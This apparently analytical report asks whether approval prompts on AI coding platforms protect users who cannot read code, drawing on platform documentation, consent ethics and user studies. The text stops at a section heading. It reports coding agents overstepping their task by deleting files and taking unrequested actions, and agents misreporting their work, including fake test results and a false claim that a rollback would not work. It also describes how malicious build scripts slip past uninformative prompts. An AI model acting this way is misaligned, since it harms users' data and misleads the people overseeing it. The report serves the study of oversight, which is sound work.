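# Whether approval prompts protect non-programmers who build software with AI agents

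## The platforms, their users and what they ask permission for

Vibe coding is a way of making software in which a person describes a program in ordinary language, an AI model writes it, and the person tries it out and asks for changes without reading the code. Vibe-coding platforms are online services that offer this to the public, and they often host the finished app too. Lovable, Replit, Bolt and Base44 are among the better-known ones. On these platforms, an AI agent builds the app. An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write answers, such as creating files, running programs and setting up databases. Some platforms stop the agent at certain points and ask the user to allow or refuse a stated action. These requests are called approval prompts, and it is uncertain how useful they are when the user cannot read code.

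The name "vibe coding" comes from Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer who posted in February 2025 about letting a model do the work. Karpathy accepted every change the tool offered, no longer read what had changed in the code, and pasted error messages back in without comment. In *Vibe Coding*, the software author Fowler (2026) describes forgetting that the code exists as the whole point of the practice. Fowler uses a separate term, "agentic programming", for professionals who let a model write all the code but still review it. Fowler thinks vibe coding suits people with no programming knowledge, as long as they only make disposable software for themselves or for a few people who accept the risks.

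Early research looked at programmers. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed about eight and a half hours of recorded sessions. They dropped a planned comparison between programmers and non-programmers because none of their recordings showed a person without programming expertise. They found that people still used their expertise to scan code quickly and to judge when to take over by hand. A non-programmer operator, someone who directs a coding agent but cannot read the code, commands or database statements it produces, lacks that expertise.

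### From a request to a running app

Lovable teaches newcomers by having them build a customer-records tool for a small business entirely by typing requests. The first request is for a simple tool to manage clients, deals and invoices. The agent responds by writing the frontend, the part that runs in a visitor's browser. The second request is to store each client's name, email, phone number and notes. This requires a backend, which stores information and does work outside the browser. Lovable either switches one on automatically or asks in the chat first, depending on a setting. The agent then creates the database tables, which work much like spreadsheets, with a row for each client and a column for each detail. Lovable tells readers, "You don't need to touch databases yourself." Later requests add a login page, contract uploads, a daily summary email at 7 a.m. and online payments.

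The AI agent turns each request into technical steps. The user, who might be a dog groomer building a booking app, sees those steps only if a prompt or menu displays them.

A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system that can run programs and change or delete files. For example, `ls` lists the files in a folder, and `rm bookings-old.csv` deletes that file without keeping a copy in the recycle bin.

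A diff displays the lines that a change removes from a file and the lines it adds, with a minus or a plus sign in front:

```
- const maxBookingsPerDay = 10
+ const maxBookingsPerDay = 100
```

This example diff raises the app's limit from ten bookings a day to a hundred. A reader with no training might guess that, but real diffs can run to hundreds of lines across many files.

A migration is a recorded change to the structure of a database, usually written in the database language SQL. For example, `ALTER TABLE bookings ADD COLUMN phone text;` adds a phone number field to every booking. The similar-looking `ALTER TABLE bookings DROP COLUMN phone;` deletes that field and every phone number customers have entered.

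The production database is the one the published app and its users depend on, while a development copy holds made-up entries for testing. If the agent empties the groomer's production database, the groomer loses the record of who is coming on Saturday, whereas emptying the development copy erases only made-up entries. Platforms differ in how much they restrict the agent's access to production data. Replit (2026) gave its agent read-only access in February, so the agent can look up data but not change it. In Lovable, drafts share a database with the published app, and edits in the database view change it directly.

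### Who the operators are

The companies market their platforms to people who could not build software by hand. Bolt advertises its quick-start guide with the words "no code required", and Base44 describes a no-code builder that turns an idea into an app, including the design, databases, user management and hosting. For years, Replit was a tool for people who programmed or were learning to. Then, in January 2025, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, told the news site Semafor, "We don't care about professional coders anymore," according to *The Declaration That Shocked Silicon Valley* (2025). In Asplund's *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention*, a former product leader at the company described a shift in Replit's users from students, teachers and early-career engineers to business people without technical training who build internal tools and personal software.

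How many users lack the training is harder to establish. The most prominent figure comes from Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which draws on usage data from January 2025 to May 2026 and on a user survey. Lovable reports that 80% of the people building on the platform work in roles they class as non-technical, and that nearly two-thirds come from outside the technology industry. The Next Web points out in *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* that nobody has audited these numbers. They also describe people's jobs rather than their ability to read code, and a designer or founder in a non-technical role may still read a fair amount of it.

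A figure for Replit has the same problem. Index.dev (2025) reports, second-hand, that 58% of the platform's business users are not software engineers, but that group includes data scientists, at 8%, most of whom presumably write code for a living.

Prior coding experience is a better measure of who is a non-programmer than job title. *How Businesses Are Using Vibe Coding and the Risks They Face*, a survey by the web-hosting company 20i, found that 51% of the vibe coders surveyed had little or no coding experience before they began using AI. Since 73.5% felt confident generating code without a developer's support, many of the confident respondents must have been among that 51%. About a quarter of respondents listed difficulty understanding the code as a problem.

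In Asplund's *Marketing executive at Bolt.new on AI code editor adoption patterns*, a former marketing executive at Bolt said the biggest misconception about these products is that they are for people who cannot code, because in most cases the output still needs technical work before it can go into production. That account concerns Bolt's early growth, and the models have improved a great deal since, but it is still a reason to expect the mix of users to vary between platforms. The figures support only a rough estimate, such as "half or more".

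These operators also build more than throwaway software. Lovable reports an average of 720 million monthly visits to projects on its platform, and eight in ten of its users intend to make money from what they build. They make online shops, inventory systems and HR tools, which hold other people's data, so problems with these apps usually harm other people as well as the builder.

### A plan, an action, a finished change, a class of actions

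"Approval" covers several different transactions on these platforms, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the rest.

Replit typically asks the user to approve a whole plan before the agent carries it out. In Plan mode, as Replit describes it, the agent draws up an ordered task list, and the user can revise it, cancel it, or have the agent start building, either in the current session or in the background. The expanded plan sets out what the agent intends to build and why, what counts as done, what is out of scope, and the numbered steps. Replit, which compares the user to a coach and the agent to a quarterback, recommends that users check whether the plan solves the right problem, whether anything is missing or out of scope, whether a smaller version could come first, and how to test the result before they approve it. A groomer can answer most of these questions,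 but they are about the app, so a plan can pass every check without the user knowing what commands the agent will run.

Bolt and Base44 also have planning modes. In Bolt's Plan Mode, the agent can read the project and its database but can't change either. Clicking "Implement this plan" switches to Build Mode, in which the agent can change the database. The equivalent in Base44's *AI chat modes* is Discuss mode, which has buttons to view, approve or reject a plan. Both companies recommend planning partly because it saves the credits or tokens that customers pay for, so an operator may well see it as a way to save money rather than a safeguard.

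Approval of a single action comes later, when the agent is already at work and stops at a particular step, and it is much narrower. v0, an app builder from the hosting company Vercel, asks for this kind of approval for shell commands. In the May 2026 version of Vercel's *Terminal commands*, the operator gets a card showing the exact command and approves or denies it. Under Lovable's "Ask each time" setting, the agent stops whenever it needs a given permission, and the prompt for some database changes contains the SQL itself. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* covers a related product, an agent for office work advertised as "no terminal required" (a terminal is the window for typing shell commands). Its Manual mode pauses for actions that need approval and offers Allow and Deny. Until recently this mode was called "Ask before acting". In this report, an ask-before-acting mode is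 any setting under which the agent must get approval before some or all of its actions.

Sometimes the operator approves work that the agent has already finished. Replit's background tasks run apart from the main version of the app and appear on a board with columns for drafts, active work, work ready for review and finished work. The main version does not change until the operator reviews a task and applies its changes. This is useful for people who cannot read code, because they can click through a finished change and see whether it works. However, clicking through it will not reveal a fault with no visible symptom, such as a customer table that any stranger can read.

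The widest form of approval is a standing rule, a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a whole class of actions. Each of Lovable's backend permissions can be set to "Always allow", where the agent acts without asking, "Ask each time", or "Never allow", where the agent does not act and says so in the chat. An operator who leaves "Modify database" on "Always allow" has in effect approved every ordinary change to the database's structure, including changes nobody has thought of yet.

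Platforms differ in how plainly they word standing rules. Lovable's permissions have names like "Add data" and "Read analytics". In v0, the operator edits lists of patterns, where `Bash(git push:*)` in the "ask" list means that the agent must check before sending code to a shared repository. Writing that rule takes more knowledge than answering the prompt it produces. Base44 has an "Auto approve" switch that lets most steps that would otherwise pause run on their own. The switch applies to the whole app, so one editor's choice also applies to everyone else who builds in it.

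### What happens if nobody touches the settings

Operators rarely see all of these forms of approval, because the default settings remove many of them. The table lists the defaults given in the latest documentation, dated between August and November 2026.

| Product | With the settings untouched | What still waits for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable | "Always allow" for most backend permissions | Little in the backend; the agent refuses some risky database changes outright |
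| Replit | The agent often proposes a plan by itself, but the operator should ask it to wait before building | Finished changes from background tasks |
| Base44 | Build mode, which acts on a request at once | Changes that widen access to data, even with "Auto approve" on |
| Vercel (v0) | Auto mode: commands on an approved list run, and the agent judges whether to ask about unlisted ones | Commands under an "ask" rule |
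| Anthropic (Claude Cowork) | Auto mode on most paid plans, as a gradual rollout; Manual on Enterprise plans | Permanent deletion of files |

During 2026 the platforms mostly moved towards fewer prompts. In May, v0's default mode asked the user about every command outside a built-in list of mostly harmless ones. By August, the agent could decide how to handle commands that no rule covered. Anthropic is making Auto the default for individual subscribers. In Auto, an automated check replaces the question to the user for most actions. Replit has merged its separate Plan mode into ordinary conversation and now advises people who want to review a plan first to tell the agent to wait.

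Lovable has moved slightly the other way. In July, all nine backend permissions in its settings table were set to "Always allow", including the one for changing the database's structure. By November, the company said that "most" were. One exception is the permission for changes that could break the published app, such as deleting or renaming a column. The agent now refuses to make these changes unless the operator has changed the setting.

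Companies have reasons to drift away from asking for permission. In March 2026 a customer complained on Replit's forum, in *Agent 4 Task Approval Inefficiency*, about having to approve each task before the next could begin. The customer had been spending about $500 a day on hundreds of tasks that ran overnight, was now getting through tens, and wanted Replit to restore the control for accepting changes automatically. One heavy user's complaint is weak evidence about other users, but platforms that charge by the amount of work the agent does have a commercial reason to listen to such a customer. Each prompt is also a point where a beginner might give up.

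The defaults also hide some decisions that an untrained operator could make well. When Lovable sets up a backend, it stores the data in one of three regions: the Americas, Europe or Asia Pacific. The choice is permanent. With the relevant permission on "Ask each time", the operator sees the region beforehand and can change it. With "Always allow", the usual setting, Lovable applies the workspace's default, the user's saved preference or, if neither exists, the region closest to the user. An operator with customers in Germany could choose Europe without being able to read SQL.

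The users with the least expert help nearby are the least likely to see a prompt. Cowork's Enterprise customers, who have administrators to set policy, start in Manual, while people working alone on individual plans start in Auto once the rollout reaches them. Lovable similarly lets Enterprise administrators require a request before anyone switches on a backend. There may be good reasons for this, since a large company can have compliance duties that someone working alone does not.

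For many non-programmers, the first decision is whether to turn approval prompts on. Vercel recommends v0's Ask mode for sensitive projects and production data. Anthropic suggests that Cowork users consider Manual for work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name. Both recommendations assume that users will catch a bad action if they see it before it runs.

That assumption needs evidence when the operator cannot understand the action they are asked to approve. They would have to recognise overreach, an action beyond the task they set, and refuse it on the twentieth prompt as well as the first. The refusal would also have to hold. If people without training approve nearly everything, turning on prompts slows them down without protecting anyone.

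Even then, the prompts could affect who takes the blame. An approval records that a particular person allowed a particular action, and companies already rely on the user's acceptance in their wording around these settings. Vercel reserves v0's least restricted mode for projects "where you accept the risk of unrestricted commands", and Anthropic reminds its customers that "no mode replaces your judgment". A prompt that fails to prevent a deleted database might still make the deletion the groomer's fault. Whether prompts prevent harm to these operators is a separate question from whether they shift responsibility onto them, and operators are worst off if prompts shift responsibility without preventing harm.

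## What an operator must understand to give informed approval

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp discuss the conditions that doctors and researchers commonly use to judge whether a person's consent is valid. The person must receive the relevant information (disclosure), understand it (comprehension), choose freely (voluntariness) and have the mental capacity to decide (competence).

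Faden and Beauchamp also point out that "informed consent" has two meanings. It can mean that a person understood a proposal and deliberately authorised it, or that the person's consent satisfied an institution's rules. A patient who signs a hospital form without understanding it has consented only in the second sense. A click on "Approve" can have the same defect, because the platform treats it as permission whether or not the operator understood the request.

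Approval of a coding agent's action is informed if the operator understands what the action will do, what it puts at risk and what would happen if they refused it.

### A prompt about two name columns

Suppose a shop owner has built an online shop with Lovable. The customer table has one column for first names and another for last names, and the owner asks the agent to merge them into a single name field. The owner has switched the permission that covers deleting columns, "Execute backward incompatible database migrations", from its default of refusal to "Ask each time", so Lovable shows the SQL first. The SQL might look like this:

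```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN full_name text;
UPDATE customers SET full_name = first_name || ' ' || last_name;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN first_name;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN last_name;
```

The first line adds an empty column for full names. The second fills it with each customer's first and last names, separated by a space. The last two lines delete the old columns and everything in them. This is an ordinary way to do what the owner asked.

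It can still lose data. In PostgreSQL, the database system that Lovable uses, joining text to a missing value produces a missing value. If a customer gave only a first name and the app recorded the last name as a missing value, the second line leaves that customer's full name missing too. The third line then deletes the first name, and the shop has no name for that customer. A programmer who knows PostgreSQL may notice the danger but cannot tell from the SQL whether any such customers exist.

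The owner needs to know several other things that are missing from the SQL:

- Whether the data is live. It is, because the published shop uses this same database.
- Whether a copy exists. The owner can export the whole database beforehand, and would be wise to, since Lovable mentions no automatic backup in its guide to the database.
- What depends on the old columns. The order confirmation may greet customers by first name, and a packing list may sort them by last name. Lovable updates the app's code to match the new structure, but the app can still break.
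- What else will run. On Lovable's current setup, the agent can apply earlier changes that are still waiting in the project's code at the same time. One of them might be a file that a colleague added weeks before through a connected code repository.
- What happens after a refusal. Lovable's guide does not cover what the agent does next, so the owner might expect to lose the feature. In fact there is a safer way to build it, which is to add the combined column and leave the old ones in place.

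Most owners would probably choose the safer way if they knew about it. They would still get their single name field, and they could do the deletion later or never.

### Which conditions the prompt meets

The competence requirement is easy to meet here. In medical ethics, competence means the capacity to weigh information and reach a decision, and patients can have it without medical training. The shop owner runs a business and can decide whether a tidier customer form is worth some risk to the customer list.

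The owner's approval is also mostly voluntary. Nobody forces the owner to click "Approve", and the merge was the owner's idea. The owner is under some pressure, because the agent sits idle until it gets an answer. An owner who doesn't know what happens after a refusal may also feel that approving is the only way to get the feature.

The prompt shows the exact text of the action but discloses too little for informed approval. Doctors have to tell patients what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding, such as the risks, the likely benefits and the alternatives. A surgeon who gave a patient only an accurate technical description of every incision would not meet that standard. The SQL likewise sets out the full procedure but does not mention the backup, the live customers or the safer alternative.

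An operator may not understand what a command will do for two reasons. The first is that the operator cannot read code, which training or a good translation could fix. The second is that the command's effects can also depend on things outside its text, such as which customers left a field blank, and even a perfect translation of the text would not include that information.

### Reading code with little or no training

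People who have taken only one programming course often cannot correctly predict what AI-written code will do. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 university students who had completed one introductory course. In each of five tasks, the student first read a plain-language description of a small piece of code and predicted what it should produce from three inputs. The student then read AI-written code for the same job and predicted what it would produce. Students got all three predictions right in 59.3% of the tasks when working from the description, but in only 32.5% when working from the code.

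Half of the tasks used faulty code. In one, the code was supposed to reverse each word in a list and sort the results, but the faulty version then reversed each word back. The researchers had warned the students that the code might contain bugs. Even so, 29 of the 32 students at least once gave the same answer for the code as for the description, although the code produced something else. They seem to have read the intention into the code. A shop owner looking at an approval prompt could easily make the same mistake, because the owner knows what they asked for and the agent presents the SQL as its answer.

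The code came from Code Llama, which is now well out of date, and today's models make fewer mistakes of this kind. Predicting an exact result is also harder than getting the gist. But these were beginners' exercises, and the students had more training than many people who use vibe-coding platforms. Students also failed about four in ten of the description tasks, and those who had grown up without English did worse on them. Translating a prompt into plain English would help, but some operators would still misread it.

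People who build software on a platform may hardly look at the code. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 students who spent an hour making a budgeting app on Replit. Only about 7% of their recorded interactions involved code or logs, the records a program keeps of its own activity, while almost two-thirds involved trying out the app. Four of the nine students from an introductory course read code at some point, compared with nine of the ten from an advanced software engineering course. On average, 29% of the introductory students' prompts were debugging prompts that gave the agent almost no information, such as a complaint that the app still wasn't working, compared with 8% for the advanced students.

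The students mostly tried ordinary cases when testing the app. Unusual inputs, such as negative numbers or empty fields, made up about 2% of their interactions with it. A shop owner who tested the merged name field this way would probably enter a customer such as Anna Schmidt, see the full name appear correctly, and never open the record of a customer who had left the last name blank.

Some operators hand the judgement back to the agent. *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a video of a coder without professional training who spent about an hour sending 31 consecutive prompts that contained only error messages. The coder hoped that the agent would eventually fix the problem, and envied senior developers who could recognise the terms in the errors. The coder also asked the agent whether an error was important and whether it needed fixing. An operator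 responding to an approval prompt has to make much the same kind of judgement. This is only one person, though, and another coder in the study who also lacked professional training, but had a background relevant to the project, repeated requests much less often.

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups found AI-written code useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and they knew it could look correct and still behave incorrectly. But non-developers were more likely than either of the other groups to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code. They were also the only group in which anyone reported never checking code before using it, while about 45% of professionals said they always checked.

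These are self-reports, and most respondents used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Still, the answers suggest that a general warning about AI mistakes would add little to an approval prompt, since people without training already know AI makes them. Practice seems to matter more. Fawzy and colleagues found that people who did more coding without AI checked AI-written code more often. The three experience groups no longer differed significantly once the researchers accounted for practice and time with the tools.

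Even professionals understand some code much better than other code. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers working with agents. Nine, all working within their own expertise, carefully reviewed every change. Three others, doing unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code but watched the agent's decisions closely, and two of them rejected extra software it tried to install. General experience helped them spot a doubtful step without following every line, which a shop owner would find much harder. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) adds that developers generally understood AI-generated code less well than their own code.

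### Commands that do not reveal their effects

The best evidence that experts also struggle with approval prompts comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files on people's computers. 205 of the reports came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

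The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define a set of labels for the causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. Among the incidents and attacks with a known outcome, 40% led to losses that the user could not fully recover.

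One of their examples of an uninformative prompt begins with a trivial request, to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called `foo`. Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, responded by asking for permission to run a script. These are its main parts:

- `set -e` stops the script if a command fails.
- `if [ ! -f ../foo ]` begins a check that the file exists. If it doesn't, the script prints an error and stops.
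- `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo` replaces every "hello" in the file and overwrites the original.
- `rg -n "replaced|hello" ../foo || true` searches the file for both words, so that the agent can see the result.

Only the `sed` command changes anything. A programmer can work that out with a little effort, and would know that the two dots before `/foo` point to a file outside the current folder. An operator who doesn't program sees a long string of unfamiliar symbols in reply to a one-line request.

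One of the prompt's options was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". An operator who picks it approves a harmless edit and also lets the agent run `sed -i` again without asking, though the command can overwrite many other files. To see the difference between approving the edit and approving the command, the operator would have to know what `sed -i` does in general, which is much more than they need to know about this one edit.

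Shorter commands can reveal even less. `python3 setup.py` means "run the program in the file setup.py", and it looks routine because programmers have long used files with that name to install software. The prompt does not show the file's contents, so anyone who approves the command lets the agent run whatever code is there. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar danger with a common command for building a program. If one of the program's downloaded components is malicious, the build can run a hidden script that reads the user's login key, while the approval prompt shows only the ordinary build command.

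Experts have an advantage with such commands because they know where to look. A programmer can open `setup.py` before approving, although the file may start other programs that also need checking. Reading the command more carefully would not help, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that users cannot make informed approvals from prompts like these. Their system, YoloFS, shows people which files an agent has changed before the changes become final.

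We cannot estimate from public reports how often any of this happens. Nobody knows how many prompts people answered without trouble over the same two years, and someone who has lost a folder of family documents is much more likely to post about it than someone who has lost nothing. The reports probably come mostly from programmers, given how many are from GitHub. They are therefore weak evidence about shop owners, but fairly good evidence that being able to read code does not always make a prompt informative. The count of 31 may also be too low, since a person who misunderstood a prompt may never realise that it was part of the problem.

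### Android permissions as a precedent

Phone makers have already tried telling people in ordinary words what software will be able to do. Before a user installed an app, early versions of Android showed a list of permissions, such as "Read calendar events" and "Directly call phone numbers". Users could accept the whole list or cancel.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports on an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 more. In both studies, about 17% of people looked at the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory study, 42% did not know that the permissions list existed. Survey respondents also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as fully correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. Only 3% of respondents got all three questions fully correct,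 and 21% of all answers were fully correct, though 53% included at least one right option.

Some of the wrong answers probably came from how Android presented the permissions. The permission to make phone calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Of the people who answered that question, 30 correctly chose placing phone calls, but 27 chose charging purchases to a credit card, which the permission did not allow. Felt and colleagues suspected that many people had relied on the heading. A prompt headed "Tidy up customer names" could mislead a shop owner in a similar way, even with an accurate description underneath.

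A fifth of the laboratory participants, however, could describe in detail a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. About a quarter had learned from reviews what a permission meant or why an app requested it, so a few knowledgeable users could help others. An operator has no such help with a new migration, because nobody has run that SQL on that database before.

*The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) explains that newer versions of Android dropped the permission list at installation and instead ask for permission when an app requests the sensitive data. Approval prompts also interrupt the work, so an operator is much less likely to overlook them. The low attention figures from 2012 therefore apply to approval prompts less well than the comprehension figures do. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*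 (2026) cites the 2012 study in examining how well people can understand descriptions of AI agents' add-on skills.

### The comparison with surgery

Requiring this much understanding might seem unfair. Patients validly consent to surgery without knowing how to perform it, and by the same reasoning, a shop owner should not need to know SQL to approve a database change.

I think this objection is right about what the owner needs to understand. An owner who can't read code could still make a good decision after reading and understanding something like: "This permanently deletes the first-name and last-name columns for 1,240 real customers. 35 of them will be left with no name. You can have a single name field without deleting anything."

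But the prompt with the SQL may still not be good enough. A surgeon explains the consequences to the patient and also owes the patient a duty of care, a legal obligation to act with reasonable skill that the patient's consent does not remove. The patient is consenting to an operation that a trained person has already judged to make sense. When a prompt shows SQL to the shop owner, there may be no trained person involved, and the owner may be the only human who checks the change.

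Patients also consent to an operation as a whole, and the surgeon does not ask them which blood vessel to clamp. If surgery is the model, it supports asking the owner to approve a plan ("merge the two name fields, and keep the old data") and making someone competent responsible for the steps. It gives little support for asking the owner about each command.

An agent could do part of the surgeon's job by explaining its action in plain language, and current models can often do this well. But the agent that explains the action is the same one that proposed it. If it overlooked the customers without last names when it wrote the SQL, it will probably overlook them in the explanation too.

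Agents have also given wrong accounts of what they had done. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% made false claims, such as presenting fake test results. One agent said there had been no problems just after it erased a file, and another, on Replit, wrongly told its user that a rollback would not work. These cases all come from reports of failures, so they do not show how reliable agents' explanations are in everyday use, where they may nearly always be correct. They do show that an operator can get a reassuring explanation when a warning would have helped.

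Surgeons make mistakes too, and some patients sign forms they have not understood. But a surgeon can usually draw on the results of many earlier operations of the same kind, while the agent may have written its SQL a few seconds ago. The patient also bears the risk they consent to, whereas much of the shop's data belongs to customers, who have no say in the decision.

The platform's ordinary software can establish some of the facts the owner needs without relying on the agent. It can count the customers whose names would disappear, confirm that the database is live and check whether a recent backup exists. An explanation built on those facts would be more trustworthy than the agent's summary. It would still be incomplete, because something outside the platform may depend on the old columns, such as an accountant's spreadsheet that expects first and last names in separate columns.

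## Whether people without software training refuse unwanted actions

Even a prompt in plain language protects the shop owner only if the owner refuses the right actions. An owner who approves everything is no safer than with the prompts turned off. The owner also has to approve the actions needed to build the app, because refusing everything would keep the customer table safe but produce no app.

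Approval prompts therefore protect people only if they can discrimin­ate, refusing unwanted actions while approving wanted ones. The hit rate is the percentage of unwanted actions a person refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the percentage of wanted actions they refuse. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives a rough discrimination score out of 100. People who refuse everything score 0 (100 minus 100), as do people who approve everything (0 minus 0) and people who toss a coin (50 minus 50).

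A high hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns AI models that check recommendations, gives the example of a 99% hit rate with a 58% false-alarm rate. Such a checker catches almost every bad recommendation but also rejects more than half of the good ones, so it scores only 41 (99 minus 58).

### A simulated day with an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most direct test with people outside the software industry. In August 2026, 113 US adults each supervised a fictional AI assistant through one scripted day. It sorted their inbox in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening. Eleven of the 18 actions it attempted were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other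 seven were overreach, such as reading the participant's bank transactions to help with budgeting.

The prompts used everyday words, like "Read your private messages", and showed the data, recipient or amount involved. They did not show whether an action was part of the task, so participants had to compare it with what they had asked for.

Yan compared three designs:

- **Per-action approval.** 34 participants allowed or denied all 18 actions one by one.
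- **Automated review.** An AI model had judged the actions beforehand. Eight ran without a prompt, and the 44 participants in this group decided on the other ten.
- **Standing rules.** 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The assistant could act automatically, ask first, or never do it. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

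Yan preregistered the experiment by filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

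After adjustment for the specific actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved by standing rules was too small and uncertain to count as a real saving.

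Participants rarely refused actions they needed. They allowed 94.1% of required actions under per-action approval and 96.9% under automated review. The rate was also high under standing rules, where "never" rules blocked only 11 required actions in total.

People approving each action therefore refused about 60% of overreach actions (the hit rate) and about 6% of required ones (the false-alarm rate), for a score of 54. The tenfold difference shows that they were clearly reading at least many of the prompts. They took about eight seconds per decision.

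### Which actions people approved

The average hides large differences between the seven overreach actions. This table gives the share of prompts that participants approved.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
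| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The airport call shows why approving overreach is not always a failure: people can welcome an action they did not ask for. Many travellers would be happy for an assistant to confirm their flight, and some would want the insurance. Excluding the airport call, participants under per-action approval refused 68% of the overreach.

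Participants' own earlier answers are a better guide to what they did not want. Before the simulated day, they said whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, only after asking, or never. These included permanently deleting an old record that they "didn't ask it to touch". In the standing-rules group, 56 of the later prompts were for overreaching actions that the same person had said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of these prompts.

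Some may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case. The wording may also have mattered, because the earlier questions reminded people that they had not asked for the action, but the prompts did not. Yan did not test whether adding that reminder to a prompt would increase refusals.

### Rules that put off the decision

Participants rarely used the standing rules to forbid whole kinds of action, though doing so might have given the strongest protection and they had time to think when setting them. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

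There was often a good reason not to choose "never". The "spend money" category covered both the airport ride participants needed and the lounge pass they had not requested, so "never" would have blocked both. Many participants had also given different answers to the two example questions in a category, and most of those cases became "ask" rules.

But this does not account for the private-data rules. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have stopped all of it without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Participants could not have known in advance that none of the requests for private data would be useful.

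The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions to the participants for approval, and they approved 133 (66.8%). "Allow" rules let through only 15 more, so participants had individually approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran in this group.

Selection may partly explain why this group approved so much more than the people who answered every prompt. Anyone wary enough to set "never" for private data saw no prompts about it, so more permissive people answered those prompts. But selection cannot explain the whole gap. Even counting the actions that rules blocked automatically, 60% of all overreach ran in this group, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but Yan's data cannot show whether that happened.

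A real product would face a further problem. For the experiment, Yan fixed in advance which rule covered each action, whereas a product would need software to work that out. Yan separately tested an AI model on this job, and in a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. (A tool here is an operation that an agent can call on, such as sending an email.)

### A warning that participants overruled

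In the automated-review group, the AI model escalated all seven overreach actions. It also escalated three required actions: moving a promotional email to the bin, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary.

Participants knew that the assistant would ask them about actions it was unsure of. Seven of the ten prompts they saw were for overreach. Refusing all ten, which the system could have done automatically, would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked three of the eleven required actions, for a score of 73. Participants instead approved 46.1% of the overreach, and the score was 51.

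This shows that an accurate detector can lose much of its value when a person makes the final decision. That does not make automatic blocking the better design, because an assistant is not much use if it refuses actions the user wants, such as booking the ride to the airport. The model returned only "allow" or "escalate", with no reason. A prompt that said "you didn't ask for this, and it deletes a file permanently" would have given the user more of what the model had detected.

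### Feeling in control

Participants reported high control in all three designs. Their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system did not differ reliably between standing rules and the other two designs. However, people with standing rules let through an average of 4.2 of the seven overreach actions, compared with 2.8 under per-action approval.

A platform that surveyed its customers could therefore find that approval prompts made them feel in control even if the prompts did little to protect them. Customers would not easily notice the problem, because they may remember the actions they refused with satisfaction, while an action they wrongly approved may cause no visible trouble for weeks.

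Other studies have found that people checking an agent's work can be confident without being accurate. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that people doing programming tasks with an agent were often highly confident while missing faults that caused no visible failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people find errors in an agent's work. A display designed to help them improved their confidence more than their accuracy, according to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

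### When unwanted actions are rare

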